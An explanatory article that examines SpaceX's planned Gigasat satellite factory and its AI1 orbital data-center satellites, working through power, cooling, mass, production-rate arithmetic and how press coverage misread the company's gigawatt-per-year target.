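# SpaceX's Gigasat factory and the mass production of orbital data center satellites

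## What is the Gigasat factory?

Gigasat is a manufacturing complex that SpaceX is building in Bastrop, Texas, just east of Austin. Its main product will be AI satellites, which carry computers for artificial intelligence, run them on solar power and send the results down to Earth. The first design is called AI1, and SpaceX now calls its AI satellites as a group Starmind. On its *Starmind* web page, SpaceX says it plans for the factory to enable the production and launch of thousands of satellites, starting as soon as late 2027.

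SpaceX announced the factory on June 8, 2026, in a half-hour video on X, the social network it owns. Musk and Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering, spoke from the Bastrop building where the company makes user terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service. They talked mostly about rockets, satellites and chips, and spent only a few minutes on the factory. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite* reports that Musk showed the name Gigasat on a slide, and gives the size of the complex as more than 11 million square feet on more than 1,000 acres. Cooke writes in *Musk's SpaceX eyes 11M sf "Gigasat" factory in Bastrop County* that this is a million square feet more than Tesla's nearby car factory.

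The 11 million square feet is the planned full size. Quartz reported SpaceX as saying that the land it owns or has under contract "could ultimately support" that much manufacturing space, and Tesla North (2026) wrote of "building potential". Some coverage described the space as if it already existed. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk reveals his grand ambitions for SpaceX ahead of IPO* says the factory "spans" the whole area, although Musk had said in the video that work on the building for the satellites themselves had yet to start. The site is large enough, since 11 million square feet is about 250 acres and even single-storey buildings would cover only a quarter of the land.

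### Data centers on the ground and in orbit

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that people use remotely. The computers stand in racks, which are metal cabinets roughly the size of a wardrobe. Much of the other equipment supplies the racks with electricity and carries heat away, because chips turn nearly all the power they use into heat. In the video, Dahl said that the chips are small and easy enough to launch, and that the work is in powering them and getting rid of the heat (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

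An orbital data center gets its electricity from solar panels. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so the satellite pumps liquid from the chips to radiators, large flat panels that shed heat as infrared light. Lasers send the results to other satellites, including those in the Starlink network, which relays them to the ground. A question typed into a chatbot could travel up through Starlink to a satellite running the AI model, and the answer would return the same way. Musk said the satellites would orbit at a height of 600 to 800 kilometers. Light covers that distance in two to three milliseconds, so the altitude itself adds very little delay.

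SpaceX intends to use a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes over the poles and keeps a fixed angle to the Sun all year. A satellite in such an orbit that follows the line between day and night is in sunlight almost all the time, whereas solar panels on the ground produce no power at night and less on cloudy days.

One AI1 satellite is a very small data center. Musk called it "a rack of compute in space", and its design matches the power draw of a single rack-sized Nvidia computer with 72 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. Matching a large site on the ground would take thousands of satellites, which is why SpaceX needs the factory. SpaceX's share-sale prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes whole constellations of satellites acting as orbital data centers.

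Spreading the computers across satellites also limits what they can do. The prospectus lists inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers, as a suitable job, and one rack can handle many such requests by itself. Training a large new model is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. According to The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit*, complex training is out of reach for now because chips in different satellites lack that tight connection. Small experiments are possible, however, and PitchBook's *Countdown to launch* (2026) reported that the startup Starcloud had trained a language model in orbit on a satellite with an Nvidia H100 processor.

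### Why the unit is the watt

The factory's output is stated in watts, which measure the rate of energy use and don't directly measure calculation. The industry uses watts because electricity is often the hardest thing for a data center to get, and because power is a more stable measure than chips. Each new generation of processors does more calculations per watt, so a count of chips or of operations per second soon goes out of date, while the size of the power supply and its cooling stays the same.

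A kilowatt is a thousand watts, and an electric kettle draws two or three kilowatts. A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, or one million kilowatts. Each AI1 satellite should supply its computers with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, so a gigawatt corresponds to several thousand satellites.

SpaceX put the combined computing power of Colossus and Colossus II, its AI data centers in and around Memphis, at about 1.0 gigawatt in June 2026. A year of production at the rate Musk wants from Gigasat would therefore about equal the computing power of those sites. Musk also said in the video that 1,000 gigawatts is twice the electricity consumption of the United States, which would make one gigawatt about a five-hundredth of US consumption.

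Capacity in gigawatts is a poor measure of how much computing gets done. A gigawatt of 2028 chips will probably do far more work than a gigawatt of 2026 chips, and a satellite that sits idle half the day has the same rating as a busy one.

### What an annualized rate means

Musk aims to reach roughly "an annualized rate of a gigawatt per year" by the end of 2027, according to the transcript from The Singju Post. An annualized rate is the output of a short period scaled up to a full year. SpaceX could say it had met the goal by making 83 megawatts' worth of satellites (a twelfth of a gigawatt) in December 2027, even if it had made none before then.

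How much capacity would exist by the end of 2027 depends on when production starts and how quickly it grows. If production rises in a straight line from zero to the target rate of one gigawatt a year on December 31, it will average half a gigawatt a year over that period. An October 1 start would then give about 125 megawatts and a July 1 start about 250. Even a January 1 start would give only about 500, and Musk spoke of the Bastrop plants "operating at some reasonable volume" only by the end of that year. On any steady ramp of this kind, SpaceX could reach its target rate and still be far short of one gigawatt in orbit.

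Several reports confused the target annual rate with a total to be reached by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (2026) gave the yearly pace correctly in its headline, but its text said the company was targeting 1 gigawatt of orbital "capacity by the end of next year", a few paragraphs above Musk's own words about a rate. The second Miami Herald article also started with an annual pace but ended with a "target of 1 GW by end of 2027" for investors to watch. Cooke gave the goal as launching 6,500 satellites by the end of 2027. At 150 kilowatts each, 6,500 satellites come to 975 megawatts, so the number looks like a full year's output at the target rate, misreported as a goal for the first year.

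Musk did not specify whether his targets count satellites when they leave the factory or when they reach orbit. The two rates can differ for a long time if there are too few rockets. He spoke of a gigawatt a year "in terms of space AI compute" and, for the following year, of 10 gigawatts a year "to space", which suggests that he was counting launched satellites. That target is harder to meet because it requires enough rockets as well as the factory.

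Musk also said people should take the dates "with a grain of salt" because they were a best guess and "not a promise". Much of the coverage left out this caveat, but it matters for judging SpaceX later, because Musk presented the gigawatt rate as a goal he thought the company could probably reach.

### The merger with xAI and the share sale

SpaceX had no AI business of its own to put in orbit until February 2, 2026, when it took over xAI. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it makes the chatbot Grok and also owned X. The deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026). Musk presented it as a step toward space-based computing. He wrote, in a passage PitchBook quoted, that "space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale" because power sources on Earth could not meet the demand.

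SpaceX argues in its prospectus that data centers are growing faster than the power supply. According to the company, American electricity generation grew by 0.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. SpaceX also says that a solar panel in orbit can produce more than five times as much energy as one of the same area on the ground. It expects to get new chips running sooner if it does not have to wait for a power connection. Scientific American's *SpaceX's targeted $1.75-trillion valuation rests on engineering that hasn't happened yet* reports that SpaceX says it would also avoid land and water constraints.

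The argument about sunlight is sound, within limits. The one about the grid is weaker than the figures make it look, because American demand for electricity was also nearly flat for most of those years and utilities had little reason to build. SpaceX notes in its prospectus that generation in China has been growing about twice as fast. It also says it brought the first computers at Colossus online in 122 days and those at Colossus II in 91, which suggests it can find power on the ground. Musk is really asking whether it could keep doing that for 10 or 100 gigawatts, which is a fairer question.

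The video came out on June 8, just before SpaceX's initial public offering. The company was offering about 556 million shares at an expected $135 each, which would raise $75 billion and value it at about $1.75 trillion. Quartz said this would be the largest initial public offering in history. SpaceX was due to set the final price on June 11, and trading began on June 12.

The video's timing "is no accident", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*. PitchBook called the release "an unusual move" for a company in its quiet period, the weeks around a share sale when securities rules restrict what it may say to promote itself. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) described the video as promotional and said that SpaceX had tied most of its future value to orbital data centers. If so, the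 company had a strong motive that week to make them look close to ready and easy to build. Musk said in the video that he did not think the satellites were "a super hard problem" compared with what SpaceX already does.

SpaceX argues that the satellites build on things it already makes. The solar panels and other parts come from the next generation of Starlink satellites, and Musk argued that AI1 is simpler because it doesn't need Starlink's complicated antennas. The share sale was also supposed to pay for this work, and a company has to tell investors how it will spend their money. Musk said the company was raising money for a major expansion, and w.media's *SpaceX IPO puts spotlight on Musk's orbital data center plans* lists data centers in space among its priorities. SpaceX had also proposed the idea before June, when it asked regulators in January for permission to launch up to a million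 such satellites. This is weaker support for its case than it might seem, because the share sale was already in view that winter. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the xAI merger as a move ahead of an expected stock offering.

SpaceX was more careful in its legally required documents. In its filing, it warned that the orbital computing plans rested on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability". The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* contrasted this with Musk's remark in January that space-based AI was a "no-brainer". But as The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) pointed out, American law requires such warnings, and companies also write them to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the contrast is weak evidence that SpaceX privately doubts the plan. The difference in dates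 is harder to explain as legal habit. On June 3 SpaceX told investors that it expected to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028", but five days later Musk was aiming for a gigawatt a year by the end of 2027.

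## What goes into one AI1 satellite?

AI1 consists of a rack-sized computer and the equipment that powers it, cools it and keeps it in orbit. SpaceX rates the computer at 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average. Unfolded, the satellite is meant to be 70 meters across and 20 meters high, wider than a Boeing 747-8 (TechSpot, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite*, 2026). Most of that width is thin panels that fold up for launch, with the computer in the middle.

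For each satellite, SpaceX has to make or buy six main things:

| Part | What it does | Closest thing already in production |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array | Turns sunlight into electricity | Starlink solar arrays, which are smaller |
| Liquid radiator | Carries heat from the chips and sheds it as infrared light | Nothing of this size |
| Computer | Runs the AI models | Nvidia's racks for data centers on the ground |
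| Laser links | Send data to other satellites | Starlink lasers |
| Propulsion | Holds the orbit, avoids debris and brings the satellite down at the end | Starlink thrusters |
| Structure | Holds the rest together, unfolds the panels and shields the pipes | Starlink satellite bodies |

### The solar array

The panels reportedly produce about 250 watts per square meter, so 150 kilowatts takes 600 square meters, more than two tennis courts. Running the computer at full power from sunlight alone would take a larger array, because the pumps, lasers and thrusters need electricity too. If they used another tenth, the area would be 660 square meters. A new satellite also needs spare capacity, because radiation reduces the panels' output over time. The array could be smaller if batteries covered the peaks, since the 120-kilowatt average needs only 480 square meters.

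The 600-square-meter area fits the published dimensions. Two wings filling the whole 70-meter span would have to be about 8.6 meters wide, well inside the 20-meter height. The output implies that the panels convert roughly 18 percent of the sunlight above the atmosphere, which carries about 1,360 watts per square meter. Ordinary silicon cells can do that. Many satellites carry multilayer cells that convert around 30 percent. Those would shrink the array by more than a third, but they cost far more, which matters to a factory meant to make thousands of arrays.

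Even in its sunny orbit, the satellite needs some batteries. At 600 kilometers, it would pass through Earth's shadow for up to about 20 minutes per orbit during one season, and the computer would then have to run on stored power or pause.

### Can the radiator keep up?

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount of heat that a radiator can shed:

P = εσAT⁴

Here P is the power radiated in watts, A is the area of the surface in square meters, and T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect emitter's output that the surface radiates, and a good radiator coating reaches about 0.9. Because T is raised to the fourth power, a surface that is 19 percent hotter radiates twice as much heat. A hot radiator can be much smaller than a cool one and still shed the same heat.

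The June article in TechSpot gives AI1 "up to" 110 square meters of radiators. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so this could mean 110 square meters of panel with 220 square meters of radiating surface, or it could be the total for both faces. Solving the law for temperature, and leaving out heat from the Sun and Earth, gives these results:

| Radiating surface | Temperature at 150 kW | Temperature at 120 kW |
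|---|---|---|
| 220 square meters | 340 K (67°C) | 322 K (48°C) |
| 110 square meters | 404 K (131°C) | 382 K (109°C) |

Infrared radiation from Earth would warm the panels by perhaps four to seven degrees at peak power, provided they stay edge-on to the Sun. Sunlight on their faces would heat them further.

Heat flows only from hotter things to cooler ones, so the coolant has to be warmer than the radiator, and the chips warmer than the coolant. With 220 square meters of surface, this is possible, but the margin is small. Processors of this kind usually slow down near 90 or 100°C, which leaves a few tens of degrees between the chips and a radiator at 67°C. Nvidia designed the ground version of the computer to use cooling water at 45°C. In orbit, the coolant would be a little warmer than that at average load and much warmer at peak.

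If the radiator had only 110 square meters of radiating surface, it would be hotter than the chips can safely get. SpaceX could add a heat pump, which uses electricity to move heat from a cooler place to a hotter one, as a refrigerator does. Even a perfect heat pump would need at least a fifth more power to raise the heat from 60°C to 131°C, and the satellite would have to radiate that power too. But SpaceX advertises that its satellites have no chillers, which are heat pumps. The 110 square meters are therefore almost certainly the area of the panels, with both faces radiating, which would be large enough.

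The temperature also affects the choice of coolant. According to TechSpot, water is unlikely and ammonia is more plausible. Water would freeze in the radiator if the computer stopped for long, while ammonia stays liquid down to −78°C, and the International Space Station already uses it. But at 67°C, ammonia stays liquid only under about 30 atmospheres of pressure, and at 131°C it would be within two degrees of the point where no pressure can keep it liquid. Either way, each satellite would pump pressurized fluid through large, thin panels for years with nobody to fix a leak. The design has redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids, tiny grains of rock that can puncture a pipe.

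Musk dismisses doubts about cooling. At an event in March, he spoke of "a bizarre debate about radiators in space" and said SpaceX knew how to reject heat because it had 10,000 satellites in orbit (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*). Griessel thinks it remains to be seen whether the company can overcome the problem.

Musk is right that the physics allows it, as the calculation above shows. His 10,000 satellites are weaker evidence than they sound, because each sheds only a fraction of the heat AI1 would. The main ammonia system on the International Space Station can reject about 70 kilowatts, roughly half what one AI1 would produce at peak. SpaceX also says radiating heat into space cuts the power used for cooling by an order of magnitude. That may well be true, since a pump uses much less electricity than a chiller, but making the radiator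 light and reliable is the harder problem.

A radiator that sheds too little heat could reduce the amount of computing a satellite does without ruining it. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) notes that a satellite could have enough electricity for a heavy job and still have to throttle its chips because it couldn't shed the heat for long enough. Nobody can measure the lost work until a satellite has flown.

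### The Nvidia computer

In June, Musk used Nvidia's GB300 rack, rated at 140 kilowatts, as a comparison. By August, SpaceX had chosen the GB300's successor. Musk told investors on August 4 that the satellite would be "essentially an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 computer", according to the webcast transcript from SpaceX (2026). Nvidia (2026) confirmed the choice on August 24, when it was still working with SpaceX to adapt the machine for orbit.

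Vera is Nvidia's central processor (CPU), and Rubin is its graphics processor (GPU). The NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs through NVLink, a very fast connection that lets them work as one computer. Together they can hold and run an AI model much too large for any single chip.

On December 1, Nvidia (2026) presented the space version as Kyber Galaxy and said it was designing the machine jointly with SpaceX. It has the same number of processors as the ground rack, on 18 compute blades (flat trays of electronics), and nine more blades for the NVLink switches. The arrangement resembles Nvidia's ground-based Kyber racks, where the blades stand upright "like books on a shelf". Lockwood counts four GPU sockets and two CPU sockets on each Kyber rack blade, so 18 such blades would give exactly 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

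The blades plug into a midplane, a circuit board that replaces the cables in the ground NVL72. This should make assembly easier, since there is less wiring to fit and test, and it leaves fewer connections for launch vibration to shake loose. Musk said he would also use the redesign on the ground because it would cost less than the normal rack. If he does, the manufacturers will get practice building it in machines that technicians can still reach.

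Nvidia wants the computer to have a third of the mass and volume of its ground counterpart. Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for high-performance computing, put the weight at about half a metric ton, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). TechSpot was unsure whether this included the radiators and solar arrays. It probably doesn't, because GeekRadar reports that the one-third target covers only the compute package, and a ground rack of this type weighs around a ton and a half, a third of which is half a ton.

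Nvidia (2026) promises up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite, or 3.6 billion billion calculations a second, in a low-precision number format that suits AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one Rubin GPU can do 50 petaflops in that format, and 72 of them make 3.6 exaflops. So the figure is what the chips could do with all the power and cooling they need. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how much power Kyber Galaxy draws. If it draws more than 150 kilowatts at full speed, AI1 will have to run it more slowly.

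### Any vendor's chips?

SpaceX says on its website that the satellite is "AI chip vendor agnostic" and can take compute modules from any provider. But in the August webcast, Musk told investors "we're exclusive to NVIDIA".

The two statements can both be true, because the website describes what the satellite could accept, while Musk was explaining what SpaceX had decided to buy, mainly for its data centers on the ground. A satellite supplies power, cooling and a data connection, so in principle it could carry any computer that fits and can use them. SpaceX also has a reason to keep the satellite compatible with different chips. Bret Johnsen, its chief financial officer, said in June that the first satellites would use Nvidia hardware and that later ones should use chips from Terafab, the chip factory SpaceX is planning with Tesla.

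In practice, changing vendors would take a lot of work. SpaceX and Nvidia are designing the computer and the satellite around each other, and another company's computer would have its own shape, weight and cooling needs. SpaceX would have to retest the satellite with the new computer for launch and operation in space. The vendor-neutral design seems to be a plan for later generations, since Nvidia's is the only computer SpaceX has announced for AI1.

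### Radiation damage

Fast particles from the Sun and deep space can pass through a chip and flip a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It does the chip no lasting harm, but it can spoil a calculation or crash a program. Other strikes can destroy a circuit, and accumulated radiation wears chips out over the years. Sun-synchronous orbits expose satellites to more radiation than many other low orbits because they cross the polar regions, where Earth's magnetic field gives less protection.

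The traditional remedy is a radiation-hardened chip, built to withstand particle strikes. These chips are generations behind commercial ones and too slow for current AI models, so companies that want to run AI in orbit fly commercial chips and try to catch the errors. Error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit. Another method, lockstep processing, runs the same calculation on two processors and compares the answers, but it would halve AI1's useful computing power.

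Nvidia has given Kyber Galaxy some radiation tolerance and a way to recover from upsets, but it is unknown how often it will have to recover. Each Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, so the 72 together have about 24 trillion that a particle could hit. When many chips share one job, a fault in any of them can stop the work on all of them. This is tolerable for inference because the computer can rerun a failed request, but frequent restarts would reduce the satellite's output even at full power.

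There is little experience with running data center chips in orbit. Starcloud, the startup that trained a small model in orbit on an Nvidia H100, had lost an earlier GPU, an A6000, during or shortly after launch, according to SoftwareSeni's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Space-1*. The article treats the loss as a warning about commercial chips in orbit, but a chip that fails so early has had little time to absorb radiation, and launch vibration could just as well have caused the failure. The H100's success is also limited evidence, because it was a single processor and AI1 will have 72 that depend on each other.

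SpaceX plans to eventually make its own radiation-hardened chips at Terafab, but the first satellites will have to rely on Nvidia's protections.

### How much does it weigh?

SpaceX gives the satellite's efficiency as 70 kilowatts per ton, which implies a mass of about 2.1 tons if the figure refers to peak power, or 1.7 if it refers to average power. SpaceX doesn't specify which power it means, or whether the tons are metric (1,000 kilograms) or American short tons (907 kilograms), so the satellite could weigh from about 1,560 to 2,140 kilograms. A rocket limited by weight could carry over a third more satellites at the low end of that range than at the high end.

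Either mass would be very low for a machine of this size. If the ton is metric and the computer takes half of one, about 1.2 to 1.6 tons remain for everything else. Even if the thrusters, lasers, batteries and structure weighed nothing, that would allow only about 2 kilograms per square meter for the 600 square meters of solar array and 110 square meters of radiator. A rooftop solar panel weighs about 11 kilograms per square meter. Space panels don't need heavy glass or a frame to withstand wind and hail, so the target is plausible, but it leaves little room for the weight that designs usually gain as engineers turn them into hardware. If AI1 did get heavier, the factory could still make as many satellites, but each rocket would carry fewer.

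### The parts that are new to mass production

SpaceX has experience with much of what goes into AI1. The company had about 9,600 Starlink broadband satellites in orbit at the end of June, and it makes their solar arrays, lasers and thrusters in large numbers. Musk calls AI1 the easier design partly because of this overlap. But AI1 borrows most from Starlink V3, the newest generation, which SpaceX had flown only in tests as of August. In one test, SpaceX connected every satellite through every laser link, according to its president, Gwynne Shotwell.

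The radiator and the computer are the exceptions. Large liquid radiators that unfold in space exist, but agencies have built them a few at a time for projects such as the space station, with long testing and astronauts available to make repairs. SpaceX would have to make thousands of them and find every faulty weld or joint before launch. Starlink V3's cooling technology gives SpaceX a starting point, but it doesn't operate at 150 kilowatts.

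By contrast, manufacturers already build Nvidia's computer racks in volume for use on the ground, but nobody has flown an NVL72. Kyber Galaxy needs materials that don't give off vapors in a vacuum, because the vapors can settle on nearby surfaces. It also has to survive a launch and then run for years without a technician. Nvidia is aiming for a first launch in 2027, but its announcement gives no firm delivery date. That leaves SpaceX little time to learn from a satellite in orbit before the factory is supposed to reach its target rate.

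## How many satellites a year does one gigawatt require?

A gigawatt (a million kilowatts) takes about 6,670 AI1 satellites at the 150 kilowatts each one's computer can draw at peak. Making that many in a year means finishing about 18 a day. At the average of 120 kilowatts per satellite, it takes about 8,330 a year, or 23 a day.

Most of the coverage that gave a count used the peak power figure. Tom's Hardware calculated "more than 6,000" satellites a year from 150 kilowatts each, and Cooke's 6,500 probably came from a similar calculation. TechRadar's *Say hello to Elon Musk's mega new SpaceX facility* mentioned only "thousands of satellites". Ars Technica used the average, since it equated a million satellites with 120 gigawatts, or 120 kilowatts each.

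The two counts differ by almost 1,700 satellites a year, a quarter of the lower count. The average is the fairer basis for comparing a gigawatt in orbit with one on the ground, because a ground data center with a gigawatt for its computers can normally supply all of it day and night. TechSpot describes AI1's 120 kilowatts as the power it can sustain, so 6,670 satellites would sustain only 800 megawatts. But Musk didn't specify peak or average power when he set the target, and solar farms are also rated by their peak output, so SpaceX could reasonably call 6,670 satellites a gigawatt. It would need at least that many with AI1 as designed, or 5,000 if engineers raised the peak to 200 kilowatts.

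### The pace of the production line

Factory planners turn a yearly total into a takt time, the interval at which finished units have to leave the line. They divide the working time available by the number of units needed. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a factory that never stopped would have to finish a satellite every 79 minutes at the lower count. Few factories run like that, and the interval shrinks quickly with fewer hours:

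| Working pattern | At 150 kW per satellite | At 120 kW per satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days of 24 hours | 18 a day, one every 79 minutes | 23 a day, one every 63 minutes |
| 300 days of 24 hours | 22 a day, one every 65 minutes | 28 a day, one every 52 minutes |
| 250 days of 16 hours (two shifts) | 27 a day, one every 36 minutes | 33 a day, one every 29 minutes |

On the two-shift pattern, each eight-hour shift would have to finish 13 satellites at the lower count and about 17 at the higher one.

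Building one satellite can take much longer than the takt time, as long as SpaceX works on many at once. If fitting the radiator took six hours, a line with a 79-minute takt time would need five stations doing that job side by side. At 36 minutes it would need ten. Running the line for more hours therefore saves floor space and equipment but leaves less time for maintenance.

The number of satellites inside the factory follows from Little's law, a basic result in the study of queues:

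satellites in the factory = satellites finished per day × days each one spends there

If each satellite took 20 days from the start of assembly to shipment, about 365 would be in the building at any moment. If each had to spend two days in a vacuum chamber for testing, SpaceX would need chamber space for about 37 at once. That would be a strong reason to shorten the tests or check only a sample, but sampling is risky for a new machine that nobody can repair after launch.

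Every 79 minutes, the line would use about 600 square meters of solar array and 110 square meters of radiator panel, or 4 square kilometers of array and nearly three-quarters of a square kilometer of radiator a year. A shortage of either would stop the line, however fast the other stations worked.

### Rejects and stoppages

The takt times in the table hold only if every satellite passes inspection and the line never stops during working hours. To allow for rejects, planners divide the number of good units they need by the share that pass. They also subtract expected stoppages from the working time.

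If SpaceX runs two shifts on 250 days a year, it has 4,000 hours to make 6,670 good satellites, so the line must start one every 36 minutes. If inspectors reject 5 percent of the satellites, and breakdowns and missing parts stop the line for 15 percent of the time, SpaceX would have to start about 7,020 satellites in 3,400 hours, or one every 29 minutes. These losses have the same effect as raising the target by almost a quarter.

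A 5 percent reject rate might be optimistic in the first months. If assembly has ten stages, each with a 1 percent chance of introducing a fault, only about 90 percent of satellites come out without one. Most rejects wouldn't be lost, since technicians could often fix them by replacing a pump or a tray of electronics. But repairs would take up stations and skilled workers, and demand for both would be highest while the factory was trying to speed up.

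Some faults will only show up in orbit. A satellite that passes every test but then fails to unfold adds no computing power toward the target. If 2 percent failed on arrival, SpaceX would have to launch about 6,800 satellites a year to get 6,670 working ones.

### How many by the end of 2027?

If output rises linearly to the full pace on December 31, production that starts on October 1 would total 125 megawatts by year's end, or about 830 satellites at 150 kilowatts each. A July 1 start would yield 250 megawatts, or about 1,670 satellites.

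SpaceX would make most of the satellites on such a ramp near the end. With the October start, it would make about 90 in October, 280 in November and 460 in December. Multiplying December's output by 12 gives an annualized rate of only 0.83 gigawatts, even though the line would reach full pace on the last day of the month. With the July start, the annualized rate for December would be 0.92 gigawatts.

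Whether SpaceX meets the target could therefore depend on which period's output it scales up to a yearly rate. It would need to build 128 satellites in a week or about 560 in a month. The month is the better test, because a factory can stockpile nearly finished satellites and finish them in a single week.

A real factory's output is unlikely to rise in a straight line. New production lines often start slowly while workers find the faults, then improve quickly. If output doubled every month and reached the full pace on December 31, the year's total would be about 120 megawatts, half of it from December, no matter how early the first satellite left the factory. That total is nearly the same as for the straight line from October. Outsiders could therefore learn little from an early first satellite about how much capacity SpaceX will have at the end of the year. They would learn more from how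 quickly output was doubling.

### What would a gigawatt weigh?

At the 70 kilowatts per ton that SpaceX gives for AI1, a gigawatt of satellites weighs 1,000,000 ÷ 70, or about 14,300 tons. To produce that in a year, the factory would have to ship 39 tons a day. The year's output would weigh as much as 34 International Space Stations, at about 420 tons each.

This total is right only if SpaceX means the same kind of power in both figures. If the 70 kilowatts are peak power and the gigawatt is average power, the total rises to 17,900 satellites. If the reverse is true, it falls to 11,400.

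The satellites might also be heavier than advertised. On May 29, ten days before the video, SpaceX (2026) sent the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, a calculation based on a 3,000-kilogram satellite. SpaceX didn't call the satellite AI1, but it is about the same size. Its total area is 800 square meters, including 100 for the body and radiator. The other 700 would be solar array, enough for about 175 kilowatts at AI1's 250 watts per square meter. A gigawatt of 3,000-kilogram satellites would weigh 20,000 metric tons at 150 kilowatts each, or 25,000 at 120.

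The 3,000 kilograms may include a safety margin, because SpaceX was estimating how long a dead satellite would stay in orbit and how likely it would be to hit something. Air resistance slows a heavy satellite less than a light one of the same size, so a heavy one takes longer to fall and assuming a high mass makes the estimate more cautious. But 3,000 kilograms is 40 percent more than the 2.1 tons that the advertised efficiency implies at peak power, and if AI1 does weigh that much, the rockets would have to lift the extra mass.

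### Ten and a hundred gigawatts a year

Musk hopes to multiply the rate by ten every year after 2027. In the remarks that Tom's Hardware quoted, he spoke of 10 gigawatts a year in two and a half years and "maybe 100 gigawatts" in three and a half, which means the ends of 2028 and 2029. If SpaceX kept making AI1 as it is, those rates would require the following:

| Annual rate | Satellites a year | Satellites a day | Interval, working around the clock | Mass a year at 70 kW per ton |
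|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 6,670 to 8,330 | 18 to 23 | 79 to 63 minutes | 14,300 tons |
| 10 GW | 66,700 to 83,300 | 183 to 228 | 7.9 to 6.3 minutes | 143,000 tons |
| 100 GW | 667,000 to 833,000 | 1,830 to 2,280 | 47 to 38 seconds | 1.43 million tons |

In each range, the first number counts satellites at peak power and the second at average power.

SpaceX is preparing for the 10-gigawatt rate in at least one part of the supply chain. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin* (2026) reports that the company's permit filings in Bastrop describe a plant with two floors, each making 5 gigawatts of solar cells. The plant's total output would be roughly ten times what the 2027 target needs, though Starlink satellites would presumably take some of the cells. Solar cell production is also easier to scale up than production of large space radiators, because factories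 already make cells, but not radiators, in such quantities.

SpaceX has a separate plan for data centers on Earth, which doesn't count toward the orbital target. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that SpaceX planned 10 gigawatts of capacity on the ground for 2027 and has since raised the figure to about 13.

At 100 gigawatts a year, a satellite would have to leave the line every 47 seconds. Car assembly lines run at about one car a minute, so the pace isn't impossible for a factory, but these satellites, unlike cars, must unfold to 70 meters across and then work for years without service. Slashdot's *The Space-Based Data Center Hype Machine Is Already In Orbit*, which summarizes an article in IEEE Spectrum, puts the number of active satellites of all kinds at roughly 14,500, which SpaceX would build in eight days at this pace.

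In February, Musk predicted launches of a few hundred gigawatts a year within about five years. But in May, SpaceX told investors that it aimed to launch 100 gigawatts a year "over time", without giving a date, according to *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026).

SpaceX also assumes a satellite with more computing power per tonne than AI1. Space Connect reports that SpaceX, in its application to the FCC, arrived at 100 gigawatts by multiplying a million tonnes of satellites a year by 100 kilowatts per tonne. At AI1's 70 kilowatts per tonne, a million tonnes would provide only 70 gigawatts. To reach 100 gigawatts, SpaceX would have to get 43 percent more computing power out of each tonne or launch 43 percent more mass.

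At 667,000 AI1-sized satellites a year, SpaceX would reach the million it has applied for in 18 months. It could run out of places for them sooner, because it assigns only about 600,000 of the million to sun-synchronous orbits, the kind it plans for AI1, and those would be full in 11 months. The rest are assigned to orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, where a satellite spends roughly a third of its time in Earth's shadow and would need large batteries to keep its computer running.

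Filling the constellation that quickly would also be hard to reconcile with what SpaceX has told the FCC. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), the company said it would begin with far fewer satellites than the maximum so that it could measure how launches and satellites burning up affect the atmosphere before it expanded. A year at the 2027 rate would use less than 1 percent of the million places, which fits that promise. At 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would add satellites faster than scientists could study the effects of the earlier ones.

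### How long does each satellite last?

A steady rate of production can't make a fleet grow forever, because old satellites wear out. Once the first ones reach the end of their lives, new ones only replace them. The size at which the fleet levels off follows from the same law as the number of satellites in the factory:

working fleet = satellites added per year × years each one works

BCG, a consulting firm, says today's satellites usually work for five to seven years. At one gigawatt a year, the fleet would level off at 5 gigawatts, or about 33,000 AI1 satellites, if each lasted five years, and at 7 gigawatts, or about 47,000 satellites, if each lasted seven. Early failures would reduce these totals. If 3 percent of the working satellites broke down each year, the fleet with the five-year limit would level off at about 4.6 gigawatts.

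The computer may limit a satellite's working life more than the rest of the hardware does. Ars Technica's *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* (2026) assumes that data center GPUs last about five years, so SpaceX would retire some 200,000 satellites a year from a fleet of a million. Replacing them with AI1s would take 30 gigawatts of production a year, thirty times the 2027 target. At the 2027 rate, SpaceX would need 150 years to make a million satellites, and nearly all of them would have worn out by then.

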